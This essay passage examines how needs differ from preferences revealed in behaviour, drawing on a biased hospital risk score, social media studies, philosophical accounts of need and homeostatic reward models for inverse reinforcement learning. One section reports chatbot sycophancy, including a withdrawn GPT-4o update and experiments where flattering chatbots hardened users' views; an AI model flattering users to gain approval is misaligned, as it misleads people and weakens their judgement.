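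An old man in an overcrowded flat may want to move and be in much the same circumstances as the council's tenants, but never have applied for council housing. He is in need by every definition except expressed need. Bradshaw called such people "the iceberg below the waterline" and suggested that a council might put them ahead of applicants who already have adequate housing. A system that learned from the waiting list would never find him, while one that looked for people similar to current tenants might, but it would also copy any mistakes the council made in choosing those tenants.

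A case can meet or fail each of Bradshaw's four definitions of need, which gives 16 combinations, and he went through 12. He left out the four in which someone demands a service without feeling a need for it, which he assumed does not happen. The woman who renews an old order for medicine she never opens is a counterexample, as are the many phone users who use a service without feeling a need for it.

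Many health economists define need as the capacity to benefit from care. The man who has Marta's illness without symptoms also needs care by this definition, because treatment would help him. A patient whom no further treatment can help may use a lot of care without needing it in this sense.

### A health score that predicted spending

Many US hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are scarce, so hospitals use commercial software to rank patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, such tools were then scoring about 200 million people a year in the United States.

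Unusually, the researchers could compare the software's inputs and scores with the later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

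The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict how much that patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need. This seemed reasonable because sicker people tend to cost more and one aim of the programme was to save money.

The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score that triggered automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At the same scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

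The laboratory results are important because a count of chronic conditions also depends partly on how much care people use. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have an undiagnosed illness. If that happens more often to Black patients, the count understates the gap.

The gap arose because hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Care for a Black patient cost on average $1,801 less per year than care for a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including transport, jobs, childcare, discrimination and distrust of doctors, but their data don't show how much each contributed.

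Black patients cost more on average than other patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker. Their use of care was still low relative to their need, so comparing average spending would have wrongly suggested that their needs were better met.

### What changed when the target changed

The study's best-known result, from a simulation, is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers compared the White patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps used illnesses that patients turned out to have, information that no score could include in advance, and never moved a sick White patient from below the cut-off to above it. The result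 shows how large the gap was but does not predict what a better algorithm would do.

The researchers trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome, to see how the choice of target affected the results. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
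|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, but the model that predicted illness was worse at finding expensive patients. A hospital that mainly wants to save money might still choose the model in the first row, but it should not claim to be ranking patients by need.

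Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues also simulated filling the same number of places in other ways. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted costs would have made the share 17.2%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%. They credit doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, but the evidence for this is weak. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores would have made the share 18.3%, which did not differ significantly from the actual share in their test.

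The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The company and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They tested this on existing data, so the result does not show how many more Black patients received help.

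In October 2019, two New York State regulators told UnitedHealth Group, which sold the product, to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it, Government Technology reported. The company replied that the researchers had found its cost model "highly predictive of cost". That was true, but the complaint was about using predicted cost to measure illness.

A model that predicts cost more accurately can be a worse guide to need. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* describes a model that is far more accurate than the standard formula at predicting the costs of people on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people. It puts 22.9% of Hispanic and 15.8% of Black beneficiaries in the tenth of people with the lowest predicted costs, compared with 12.2% and 10.1% under the standard formula. The new figures closely match those groups'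 actual costs. If some of them cost little because they have trouble getting care, a more accurate model's predictions will reflect that trouble more closely.

Obermeyer's team could not publish the patients' records, so they released artificial data generated from them. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, converted the commercial score into a prediction of chronic conditions and tested it on these data. The average prediction was close to correct, at 1.35 conditions per patient when the true figure was 1.36. But the model predicted too many conditions for healthier patients and too few for a group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions. That group made up a third of the data, and the prediction for them was too low by 0.78 conditions per patient.

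About 49% of the Black patients' records fell in the underpredicted group, compared with 33% of the White patients' records. This difference explains part of the racial gap, but within the group the score still underpredicted Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'. When Modenesi and colleagues trained a model on illness instead of cost, the overall gap was only 0.13. They also found that a model trained on cost overpredicted women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's.

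Modenesi and colleagues warn that this kind of audit cannot detect bias in the recorded outcome itself. If doctors overlook an illness in one group, a model that predicts their diagnoses perfectly will pass the audit even though it reproduces their error.

Ranking patients by illness also assumes that the sickest gain most from the programme. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, give the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator, who may have high predicted costs but can get little from a care coordinator. They studied Washington State clinics that serve people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. One group kept ranking patients by their risk of needing emergency or hospital care, while another switched to ranking them by how much the programme was likely to reduce that risk. Over four months,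 the switch was associated with 92 fewer emergency and hospital visits per 1,000 patient-months.

This is closer to the health economists' idea of need, but it is not yet strong evidence. The managers chose which clinics would switch, and several of the researchers work for the company that runs the programme and earns its money from the savings. Both groups of clinics ranked only patients in the top 30% for predicted emergency and hospital use, so a sick person who stays away from hospitals would have been on neither list. Even people who are offered a place may not take it up, because enrolment depends on contact, trust, language and knowing how to deal with the system, as *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* points out.

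### What carries over to inverse reinforcement learning

The health algorithm used *supervised prediction*, in which a program learns from past cases that come with the right answers, here the following year's costs. It did not infer a reward function, and it required no assumptions about patients' rationality and no list of their options. Doctors and insurers also had a large part in the costs, so these did not simply reflect patients' choices. We therefore can't learn from the study how often IRL goes wrong.

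It does show how an accurate fit can hide an error. The score predicted spending correctly. But equally ill people had received unequal care, so the score had to be wrong about health, even though race was not an input. An IRL model can fail in the same way. One of the student's two reward functions was wrong, yet it fitted everything she did until the syllabus changed.

Obermeyer and colleagues could switch to another target because the hospital had recorded illnesses as well as costs. IRL has no such alternative, because no database records what Marta values. A modeller who suspects an error has to change the assumptions about how Marta chooses and what she could have chosen, or look for another kind of evidence.

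### Use that people would rather do without

Records can also show heavy use where the user has no need and wishes she used less. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested this in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who let an app record what they did on their phones. They paid a random group to spend less time on social media, web browsers and YouTube for three weeks. This group cut their use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, their use was still about 19 minutes a day lower, so some of the earlier use had evidently been habit.

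The researchers gave another randomly chosen group a tool for limiting their own future use. They weren't paid to set limits, but their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. A person who is happy with all the time she spends has no reason to restrict herself. Allcott and colleagues used an economic model of habit and temptation to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The fall in use is direct evidence, but the 31% estimate also depends on the model.

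People with perfect self-control can still use something they wish did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 US college students, with real money at stake, how much they would have to be paid to give up a platform for four weeks. If everyone else stayed on, users wanted an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But if the other students at their university had to leave too, users were willing to pay for the shutdown, an average of $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram. An economist who saw only the first pair of figures would normally conclude that the platforms were worth at least that much to their users. The study estimated that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed.

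Each student's choice to open the app is sensible, because staying away while their friends are there means missing out. They would prefer a campus where nobody uses TikTok, but no student can choose that alone. Like the medicine Marta can't afford, that option is missing from the choice set, so an observer who sees only individual choices will count the students' wish to avoid being left out as value the platform provides. The amounts may not hold for older people or longer periods, but the reasoning applies to anything that people use mainly because others do.

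Platforms also use engagement, such as clicks, replies and shares, to decide what to show people next. Smitha Milli and colleagues examined the effects in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). In February 2023, they asked 806 Twitter users about tweets the algorithm had chosen for them and about the most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of the most recent political tweets.

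Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection as a whole, so engagement was some guide to what they wanted. But they did not prefer the political tweets it chose. When the researchers ranked tweets by users' stated preferences instead, angry and hostile content fell, but there were signs that users would also see less from the other political side.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

Chatbot developers face the same problem when they learn from what users like. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of its release because the update flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signal limiting flattery. In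 a small trial before the release, users had seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off.

Experiments suggest that the conflict between liking and benefit is general. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In one of two experiments, which involved 1,604 people in total, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those given a flattering chatbot became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

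A developer who looked at either return visits or ratings would conclude that the flattering chatbot was better. The experiments measured intentions soon after a conversation, so they do not show that anyone's relationships suffered, and some participants may have been right. But if a chatbot tells nearly everyone they are right, those who are wrong cannot learn that from it.

Steve Rathje and colleagues found something similar in politics in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025). Across three experiments with 3,285 people, participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them, and short conversations with these chatbots made their views more extreme and left them more certain. Participants also judged the agreeable chatbots to be unbiased, so asking them whether the chatbot was fair would not have exposed the problem.

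### What a second source can settle

Surveys could replace records of use, but people's answers are unreliable. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for it. In a famous experiment, people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the odds were identical. Answers can also change with the order of the questions, or when people are asked to price the options instead of choosing between them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that measuring a preference helps to form it.

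They also argue that people have several layers of preference, from passing urges to lasting commitments. If so, a woman who scrolls until midnight and sets a limit the next morning has shown two preferences, and neither record is simply false. To conclude that the limit reflects what she values, an analyst must assume that her decisions about tomorrow deserve more weight than her decisions about now. Many people would accept that assumption for social media, but it is less obvious for someone who plans to work every evening and keeps giving in to the urge to see her friends.

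A second source can be unreliable and still be a useful check if its errors differ from those of the first. Laboratory results helped in the health study because a kidney test does not measure how much the hospital spent. A thumbs-up is a poor check on return visits to a flattering chatbot because the flattery produces both.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, offers a formal test of whether a score predicts something other than what its designers intended. The user chooses one or more yes-or-no outcomes that are reasonable stand-ins for the target, and one that the score should not track. For a health score, the stand-ins might include kidney failure and uncontrolled blood pressure, and the outcome it should not track might be high spending in a year. The user then adjusts the score to predict each outcome as well as it can and compares the errors.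 If the errors are convincingly smaller for every health outcome than for spending, that is evidence that the score tracks illness more closely than cost. Any other result is inconclusive, though it is a reason to re-examine what the score is for.

When Coston tried the test on university admissions, the algorithm passed for gender, but the test could not establish that the algorithm predicted the intended outcomes better than it predicted race. Someone still has to choose suitable outcomes, and the test would not help if every health outcome on the list came from the same doctors who had overlooked the illness.

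A good second source can narrow down the explanation for a pattern of use, but usually leaves a further judgement to make.

| Record of use | Second source | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low medical spending | Laboratory results | Whether the patient is ill despite using little care | Whether a given programme would help her |
| Hours on a phone | Limits she sets for herself | Whether she wants to use it less | Which of her preferences should count for more |
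| Regular use of a platform | What she would pay for everyone to leave | Whether she is there only because others are | Whether people who enjoy it should lose it |
| Return visits to a chatbot | An independent opinion of its advice | Whether people return to advice that others think is bad | Whether the advice makes their lives worse |

If Marta says she is managing without the medicine but a blood test shows kidney damage, the doctor knows that her not asking for it doesn't mean she is healthy. Whether she needs the medicine then depends on how serious the damage is and whether the medicine would prevent it.

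## Say what counts as a need and how it can be known

When the doctor tells Marta that she needs the medicine, he means that she will come to harm if she doesn't take it. He is not describing her preference, because she has just said that she is managing without it. An analyst who wants to infer needs instead of preferences has to decide how much harm is enough to make something a need, and what evidence could show that the doctor is right.

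### What does she need it for?

The political philosopher Brian Barry thought that the word "need" added very little. In *Political Argument* (1965) he held that "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to Y". If someone says that Mary needs a hat, we can ask why and learn that she wants to avoid sunburn. An arsonist needs a match to start a fire, but that is no reason to give him one. The purpose is what matters in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, from which these examples come, reports that Barry made a concession about cases such as health, where the context makes the purpose clear, but still thought that the only interesting questions were about the purpose.

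If Barry is right, an analyst can't replace preferences with needs until she has said which purposes count. If she takes those purposes from what people want, she is still relying on preferences.

The philosopher David Wiggins replied that "need" has two senses. In the instrumental sense, a need can serve any purpose. In the sense he called categorical or absolute, the purpose of avoiding harm is part of the meaning, so saying that a person needs food already means that she will be harmed without it. This is why we don't ask what a baby needs its nappy changed for. A living thing can be harmed even if it has no goals, and McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, counts a plant's need for sunlight as absolute.

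Many philosophers of language are reluctant to give a word two meanings when one would do, and Guy Fletcher argues that "need" has only one. On his account, "need" works like "must" and means that something is necessary by some standard, which the context supplies. The standard is Tom's plans in "Tom needs to catch the 9:15 train" and the law in "everyone needs to lock down from midnight".

Shaw (2023), in *The Necessity of 'Need'*, accepts that "need" has a single meaning but finds something close to Wiggins's distinction in the grammar. An evil king who has ordered Tom's execution can say "Tom needs to be executed", but "Tom has a need to be executed" sounds false. Shaw's explanation is that only some of these sentences attribute a need to a person, and that they are typically about what the person's welfare requires.

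An analyst inferring needs from data can avoid most of this dispute by stating what each need is for, as Barry would ask. For example, the analyst can write that Marta needs the medicine to avoid kidney failure. The analyst then has to defend the assumption that avoiding kidney failure matters, which is not difficult. Wiggins's distinction is still useful for separating Marta's kind of need from a driver's need for petrol.

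### How much harm, and when

Wiggins also proposed a test, which Colton spells out in *To Have a Need* (2023). The test covers every way the future could realistically go from now on, except those that involve unacceptable acts such as stealing the medicine. Marta needs the medicine if there is at least one of these futures in which she comes to no harm, and she has the medicine in all the futures in which she comes to no harm.

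This test is very strict. Most people who drive without a seat belt get home safely, so it implies that they don't need one. Colton thinks we do need protection from dangers that may never hurt us, and instead defines need by comparing how good a person's life would be with the thing and without it. Where there is risk, the comparison is between expected values. Something counts as a need only if it would bring the person's life closer to a satisfactory level for at least some time.

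Suppose we could score lives from 0 to 100, with 50 as satisfactory. By this test, a medicine that raised Marta from 20 to 35 would meet a need, even though she would still be badly off. A holiday that raised her sister from 60 to 80 would not, although it would do her sister more good than the medicine would do Marta. So we can't tell from the size of a benefit whether it meets a need.

Philosophers disagree about where the satisfactory level lies. Elizabeth Anscombe thought people need whatever they require to flourish. Colton suggests that in ordinary speech the level is a life that is going well, since we start asking what a friend needs when she says things are only okay. Garrett Thomson set it much lower, at serious harm, and excluded impairments that people would recover from anyway. If a man's migraine will pass by the evening, he may need a painkiller on Colton's account but not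 on Thomson's. A low level is more useful for setting priorities, because with a high one almost everybody is in need.

A need can also exist without being urgent. Everyone has a *standing* need for sleep, even after a good night's rest, but only someone who is short of sleep has an unmet need. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that only unmet needs give other people a reason to act. If Marta has a month's supply of the medicine in her cupboard, her standing need continues, but nobody has to bring her more.

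A need that is always met may leave no trace in behaviour. People seldom do anything to get oxygen, so an observer who inferred needs from what people work hardest to obtain would miss the need for oxygen.

### From harm to a list of needs

Harry Frankfurt sorted needs by how they depend on desire. A stamp collector needs one more stamp to complete a set, but he could stop wanting the set. An addict cannot stop wanting the drug, and a sick person's need for medicine doesn't depend on any desire. Frankfurt argued that only people like the addict and the sick person are harmed by going without, so only their needs have special moral force. On this account, the man who smokes 20 cigarettes a day at any income may need them if he cannot stop craving them. On an account based on health, it is more likely that he needs help to stop.

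David Braybrooke asked what people require to be citizens, parents, householders and workers. His list of needs includes food, exercise, rest, companionship, education, recreation, sexual activity and freedom from harassment. David Miller defined needs as what a person must have for a minimally decent life in her own society. On that definition, food is a need everywhere, but literacy is a need only in some societies, including all technologically advanced ones.

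The most detailed account is *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), by Len Doyal and Ian Gough. They begin from the fact that people have very different goals. Whatever the goal, pursuing it means acting among other people, which requires a body that works well enough and the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. Doyal and Gough conclude that everyone has two basic needs, physical health and *autonomy*, their term for this ability. Autonomy depends in turn on mental health, an understanding of one's own culture, and some opportunities to take part in it.

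This answers Barry well because it works within his formula. If health and autonomy are necessary for every Y, an observer doesn't have to choose among the Ys. But the argument doesn't settle how much health a person needs. A chess player can pursue her goal with a bad heart, but a mountaineer probably can't.

Doyal and Gough then ask what contributes to health and autonomy in every culture. They list eleven such *intermediate needs*:

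- nutritious food and clean water
- protective housing
- a safe workplace
- safe surroundings
- safe birth control and childbearing
- health care
- a secure childhood
- close relationships
- physical security
- economic security
- education

The things that meet these needs, which they call *satisfiers*, can vary widely. Rice in Hunan and wheat in Gansu met the same need.

To get onto the list, something must be necessary for everyone. Doyal and Gough leave out sexual relationships because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without them. The philosopher Kate Soper called the list "somewhat puritanical".

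Des Gasper, who studies development, made a similar complaint in 1996 and added that the theory claims too much in another respect. It starts from avoiding serious harm but ends up measuring people against the best health and autonomy that any country has achieved, which in the late 1980s meant Sweden. A person could fall short of the Swedish average without being seriously harmed. In *Lists and thresholds*, Gough grants that this criticism is "well taken" but still defends having both a lower and a higher standard. An analyst can avoid the problem by saying which standard she is using.

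### Capabilities

Basic needs were the dominant idea in international development in the 1970s, but Sen's *capability approach* later displaced them. In Sen's terms, a person's *functionings* are the things she does or is, such as being well nourished, and her *capabilities* are the functionings open to her. Someone who fasts has the capability to be well nourished but is not using it.

Revealed preference uses Marta's choice set to interpret what she picked. Sen thinks freedom is valuable, so in his approach the observer also tries to measure the set itself. If Marta lost an option she had never taken, her purchases would stay the same but her capabilities would shrink.

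That makes capabilities hard to measure. Gough objects that a person's capability set includes a nearly infinite number of things she could have done but didn't. Researchers can measure a functioning instead, for instance by treating good health as a sign that someone had the opportunity to be healthy. But then they may be unable to distinguish fasting from starving, which was one reason for measuring capabilities.

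Many capabilities are also trivial, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of being able to buy a fancy sports car. Somebody has to select the important ones, and the encyclopedia argues that this takes the same work as identifying needs. Nussbaum selected ten. She began with the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and revised her list after discussions with scholars and women's groups.

Nussbaum also treats people's desires as supporting evidence. She trusts people's judgements more when they are informed, respected as equals and free from fear and desperate want. She adds that women who have gained a capability do not want to lose it. Some choose to go back to wearing a veil, for example, but they rarely want the law to force every woman to wear one. Gough, who defends a rival list, replies that Nussbaum has not systematically compared her list with what poor people value, and that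 it might keep growing if she consulted more countries. The two lists still overlap a good deal. Both include bodily health, the ability to reason about one's own life, and relationships with others.

The accounts would send an observer to collect different data.

| Account | What it looks for | What an observer would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Harm from going without, when the person can't simply stop wanting the thing | Whether she could give up the desire, and what refusal would do to her |
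| Thomson | Serious harm | Her condition with and without the thing |
| Braybrooke | Ability to fill four social roles | Whether she could work, run a household, raise children and act as a citizen |
| Miller | A minimally decent life in her society | Her circumstances compared with local standards |
| Doyal and Gough | Health and autonomy | Illness, mental health, understanding and opportunities, and the eleven intermediate needs |
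| Sen | Valuable options | What she could do or be, including what she does not choose |
| Nussbaum | Ten central capabilities | Whether she reaches a minimum level of each |

Suppose a husband forbids his healthy, well-fed wife to take a job. Braybrooke, Doyal and Gough, Sen and Nussbaum would all point to something she lacks, though an observer who checked only for physical harm might find nothing wrong.

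### Evidence that someone needs something

If needs are defined by harm, "Marta needs the medicine" implies that she would be worse off without it in some way that matters. This is a claim about cause and effect, so the direct way to test it is to compare what happens to people with and without the medicine.

Suppose a clinic has 200 patients with Marta's illness but only enough medicine for 100, so it draws lots. A year later, 30 of the untreated patients have kidney failure, and so do 5 of the treated patients. If the medicine never causes kidney failure, it protected about 25 of the 100 who received it. About 70 would have been fine anyway, and the other 5 developed kidney failure despite treatment. If needing the medicine means that going without it would certainly cause harm, only the 25 needed it, and nobody could have identified them in advance. Colton's definition also counts the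 risk of harm, so by that definition all 100 needed it.

If the clinic had sold the medicine instead, it would have learned which patients thought the medicine was worth the price. Their choices would be evidence about their kidneys only if they knew something about kidneys. Choices are therefore indirect evidence of need. Hausman takes a similar view of preferences, which he thinks are evidence of wellbeing only when people are well informed and pursuing their own interests. Inferring need from choices of rice and pork in Hunan worked because people who are short of calories usually feel hungry and know that food will help.

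The trial also can't show that Marta needs this particular medicine. Another drug might protect her kidneys just as well, in which case she needs treatment and this medicine is only one satisfier of that need. *Conceptualising Human Needs and Wellbeing* (Gasper, 2007) cites a study of humanitarian emergencies that found aid workers confusing "these people need food" with "these people need food aid". Money or jobs might have met the need for food better than food aid did.

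McLeod argues that people cannot feel their needs, although several philosophers have said that they can. If McLeod is right, even Marta has to infer her own needs. For example, a man called Al sees a pub on a long country walk, feels thirsty and says that he needs a drink. He is probably right. But if he had taken a medicine that causes thirst as a side effect, he could feel exactly the same without needing a drink. And if he had a stomach injury, he might need water and also need not to drink it. Al feels thirst, which is a symptom, and infers the need from it.

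The inference depends on general knowledge that people get from experience. McLeod compares it with learning that roses need water. We see that roses wither without water, and the best explanation is that they need it to flourish. When someone who uses oxygen for a lung condition becomes short of breath, she may know at once that she needs it, but only because she or her doctor did the reasoning earlier.

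If McLeod is right, Marta and her doctor both know about her needs by inference and from what others tell them. Marta has some evidence that her doctor lacks, because she knows how she feels, and he has the blood test, but neither is automatically the authority on what she needs.

McLeod's argument is convincing for kidneys and water, but it applies less well when the harm is itself a feeling, as with loneliness or chronic pain. A woman who says she is in pain is normally the best authority on whether she is, so her report is direct evidence of the harm. Even then, she may not know what would relieve it. In McLeod's example, a person with a sore knee can't tell from the soreness whether to take painkillers, do exercises or have surgery.

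People can also have an urge for something they don't need, or no urge for something they do. Gasper complains that writers switch between using "need" for what motivates people, what they require, and what deserves priority. They then assume that evolution has given people an urge for everything they need and for nothing else.

| | She needs it | She does not need it |
|---|---|---|
| She has an urge to get it | Water, when she is thirsty from a long walk | Water, when a medicine has made her thirsty |
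| She has no urge to get it | Insulin, when she has never heard of it | A second winter coat, when one is enough |

An observer who infers needs from effort will misjudge the cases in the top right and bottom left cells. The economist Nicholas Stern overlooked the bottom left cell when he criticised the basic needs approach in his 1989 survey of development economics. He asked in what sense needs are basic if people who can afford to meet them choose not to. The man who has Marta's illness without symptoms is an answer, because he needs the medicine he refused and his kidneys will fail without it. Stern also asked the harder questions of who decides which needs are basic and what level is enough.

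### Disputed lists and new needs

People name very different things when asked what they need. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, members of a Bedouin tribe might mention camels and good copies of the Koran, while young New Yorkers might mention fast internet and reliable trains. If answers vary this much, an analyst's list of needs may only reflect her own culture.

Needs theorists answer that much of the disagreement is about satisfiers, the things that meet a need. People in the Arctic and people in a malarial swamp both need protection from environmental hazards, but one group needs warm clothing and the other needs mosquito nets. Braybrooke adds that some needs come from a particular project, such as a violinist's need for a violin, and that a general list of needs should leave those out.

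This answer can make a list of needs hard to dispute by making it vague. Nobody will deny that people need protection from hazards, but a government can't budget for something so general. As the list gets more specific, naming nets, coats and clinics, the analyst has to rely more on evidence about what works in a particular place. Some of that evidence applies across cultures. Gough points out that tuberculosis disables people in similar ways whatever their culture calls it, and that they try to get rid of it. It is harder to show that having no recreation seriously harms someone.

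Needs also seem to change with fashion. Refrigerators, central heating and the internet were once luxuries, but many people now call them needs. A sceptic may suspect that a need is just a want that everyone has come to expect to satisfy.

An observer can test this suspicion by asking what happens to people who go without. When banks had branches in every town and employers advertised in newspapers, people without the internet missed little. If people now can't apply for a job or claim a benefit without it, going without harms them, so they have a need they didn't have before. By contrast, people may expect a new phone every two years and come to no harm if they keep the old one.

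The test works less well on Miller's account, because what counts as a decent life depends partly on what people in a society expect. If neighbours despise a family for having no television, their expectation is part of what harms the family. An analyst can still measure that harm, but she should say which society and decade her claim is about.

### Needs that cost more than anyone has

A health service that had to meet every medical need would have to pay for dialysis and transplants, and then for each new treatment that adds a few weeks of life. Critics call such needs bottomless pits. Gough argues that most needs have a limit, since beyond a certain point more food or housing adds nothing to health or autonomy, and too much of some vitamins does harm. But he admits that in health care, spending huge sums can keep producing small improvements.

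The more general reply is that a need can be a strong reason for helping someone without overriding everything else. Its weight can depend on how bad the harm is, what help would require, and who would have to give it. This avoids the absurd conclusion, but it means that measuring needs isn't enough to decide how to distribute resources.

The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with two hungry people. One is 1,000 calories a day short of what she needs and the other is 500 short, but there are only 600 calories to divide between them.

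| Rule | Calories given | Shortfall left |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to need | 400 and 200 | 600 and 300 |
| Leave equal shortfalls | 550 and 50 | 450 and 450 |

Both rules distribute food according to need, but their allocations differ by 150 calories. A rule that only minimised the total shortfall would not favour either allocation, because the total is 900 calories in both. If the first person absorbed food badly, that rule would favour the second, who is less hungry. The encyclopedia concludes that no single rule is right in every case. So even an observer who measured both people's needs perfectly would have to choose a rule on some other basis.

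### Scholars who would rather have books

If needs are facts that other people can discover, experts may use them as an excuse to overrule the people they are supposed to help. The philosopher James Griffin (1986) imagined a group of scholars who can have either an extension to their library or exercise equipment, and who choose the extension. The equipment would improve their health, which is a need, while the extension would serve only an informed desire that comes from their peculiar way of life. If needs always came before desires, anyone with an obligation to the scholars would have to provide the equipment, which Griffin thought would be odd.

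The scholars' choice is unusually good evidence of what they prefer, because both options were available, they know what books and exercise do for them, and they are not short of food or money. Their choice doesn't show that exercise is unimportant to their health. But they probably don't need the equipment, since they could get exercise by walking to the library. Exercise is the need, and the equipment is one satisfier among many, so a donor who builds the extension may leave no need unmet.

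The conflict is sharper if we replace the equipment with a medicine the scholars will go blind without. Griffin's general point was that people should weigh their needs against the other things they care about, because their own wellbeing is at stake. This is persuasive when one well-informed scholar risks her own eyesight for her work, but less so when the group votes. If nine healthy scholars choose books and the tenth is going blind, their preference doesn't settle what anyone owes her.

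Needs theorists have two replies to the charge of paternalism. First, Doyal and Gough count autonomy as a basic need, so someone who forces treatment on a competent adult frustrates one need in order to meet another. They also want decisions about satisfiers to draw on both expert knowledge and the experience of the people concerned, though they do not let participants bargain over what the basic needs are. Second, a provider can offer the means to meet a need and leave people free to decline. Gough acknowledges that he and Doyal played down this distinction between having an option and using it, and that Sen's version would help answer the charge.

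Offering options does not always work. A village that gets clean water has no reason to keep its polluted well open so that people can choose. Parents and schools don't leave small children to decide whether to eat or learn to read. If the scholars can have only one building, somebody has to decide which.

The answer is simpler when the patient is a competent adult and the medicine affects nobody else. The doctor can tell the man without symptoms what the illness will do to his kidneys and offer him the medicine again. If he understands and still refuses, the doctor can record that he needs the medicine but does not want it, and let him go home.

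## Build needs into the model

A standard IRL algorithm assigns a single number to taking the medicine, computed from the man's refusals, and has no separate term for the need that the doctor recorded. A modeller who wants the need to count as well has to add a term for it and find data that could reveal it.

### A proposal without a method

In *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence*, Watkins and Human (2022) call on developers to build AI systems that serve what people need as well as what they want. They expect needs to be much harder to identify than desires, and warn that developers easily overlook the distinction when predicting what customers will buy. If developers could measure needs, they could weigh them against commercial pressure, and a system could evaluate its own performance by the needs it had met.

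Watkins and Human leave the modelling to others. They favour defining a need as a gap between what people have achieved and what they desire to achieve. This makes needs depend on preferences again, because someone who has stopped hoping for good health would no longer count as needing it. *Needs and artificial intelligence* (Human and Watkins, 2022), a longer article, lists seven definitions from different disciplines, including one based on serious harm, but does not choose between them. Human and Watkins write "We do not propose answers" about the questions they raise.

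They do separate a need from its satisfiers and point out that one satisfier can meet several needs. This complicates any inference from behaviour. If Marta has dinner with friends every Friday, a record of her dinners doesn't show whether she goes for the food or the company. They also mention programs that search social media for signs of what people need. Such a program could find needs that people feel and write about, but would miss the man without symptoms.

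A developer who accepts the proposal still has to decide how to represent a need in the model. It could be an internal state that changes the reward, an aim that comes before all others, or a limit on what the person is willing to do.

### A reward that depends on hunger

The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed in 2011 that an animal's reward comes from the state of its body. Gutkin and two colleagues set out the theory in a recent review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025). The body regulates quantities such as temperature, water and food reserves, and each has a *set point*, the level at which the body works best. A *drive* is a number for how far the internal state is from that level. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

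r(H, K) = d(H) − d(H + K)

H is the internal state before the action, K is what the action adds to it, and d is the drive.

To simplify, suppose Marta has one internal quantity, her food reserve h, with a set point of 10 and a drive of (10 − h)². A meal raises h by 3.

| Food reserve before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward for the meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 25 | 39 |
| 5 | 25 | 4 | 21 |
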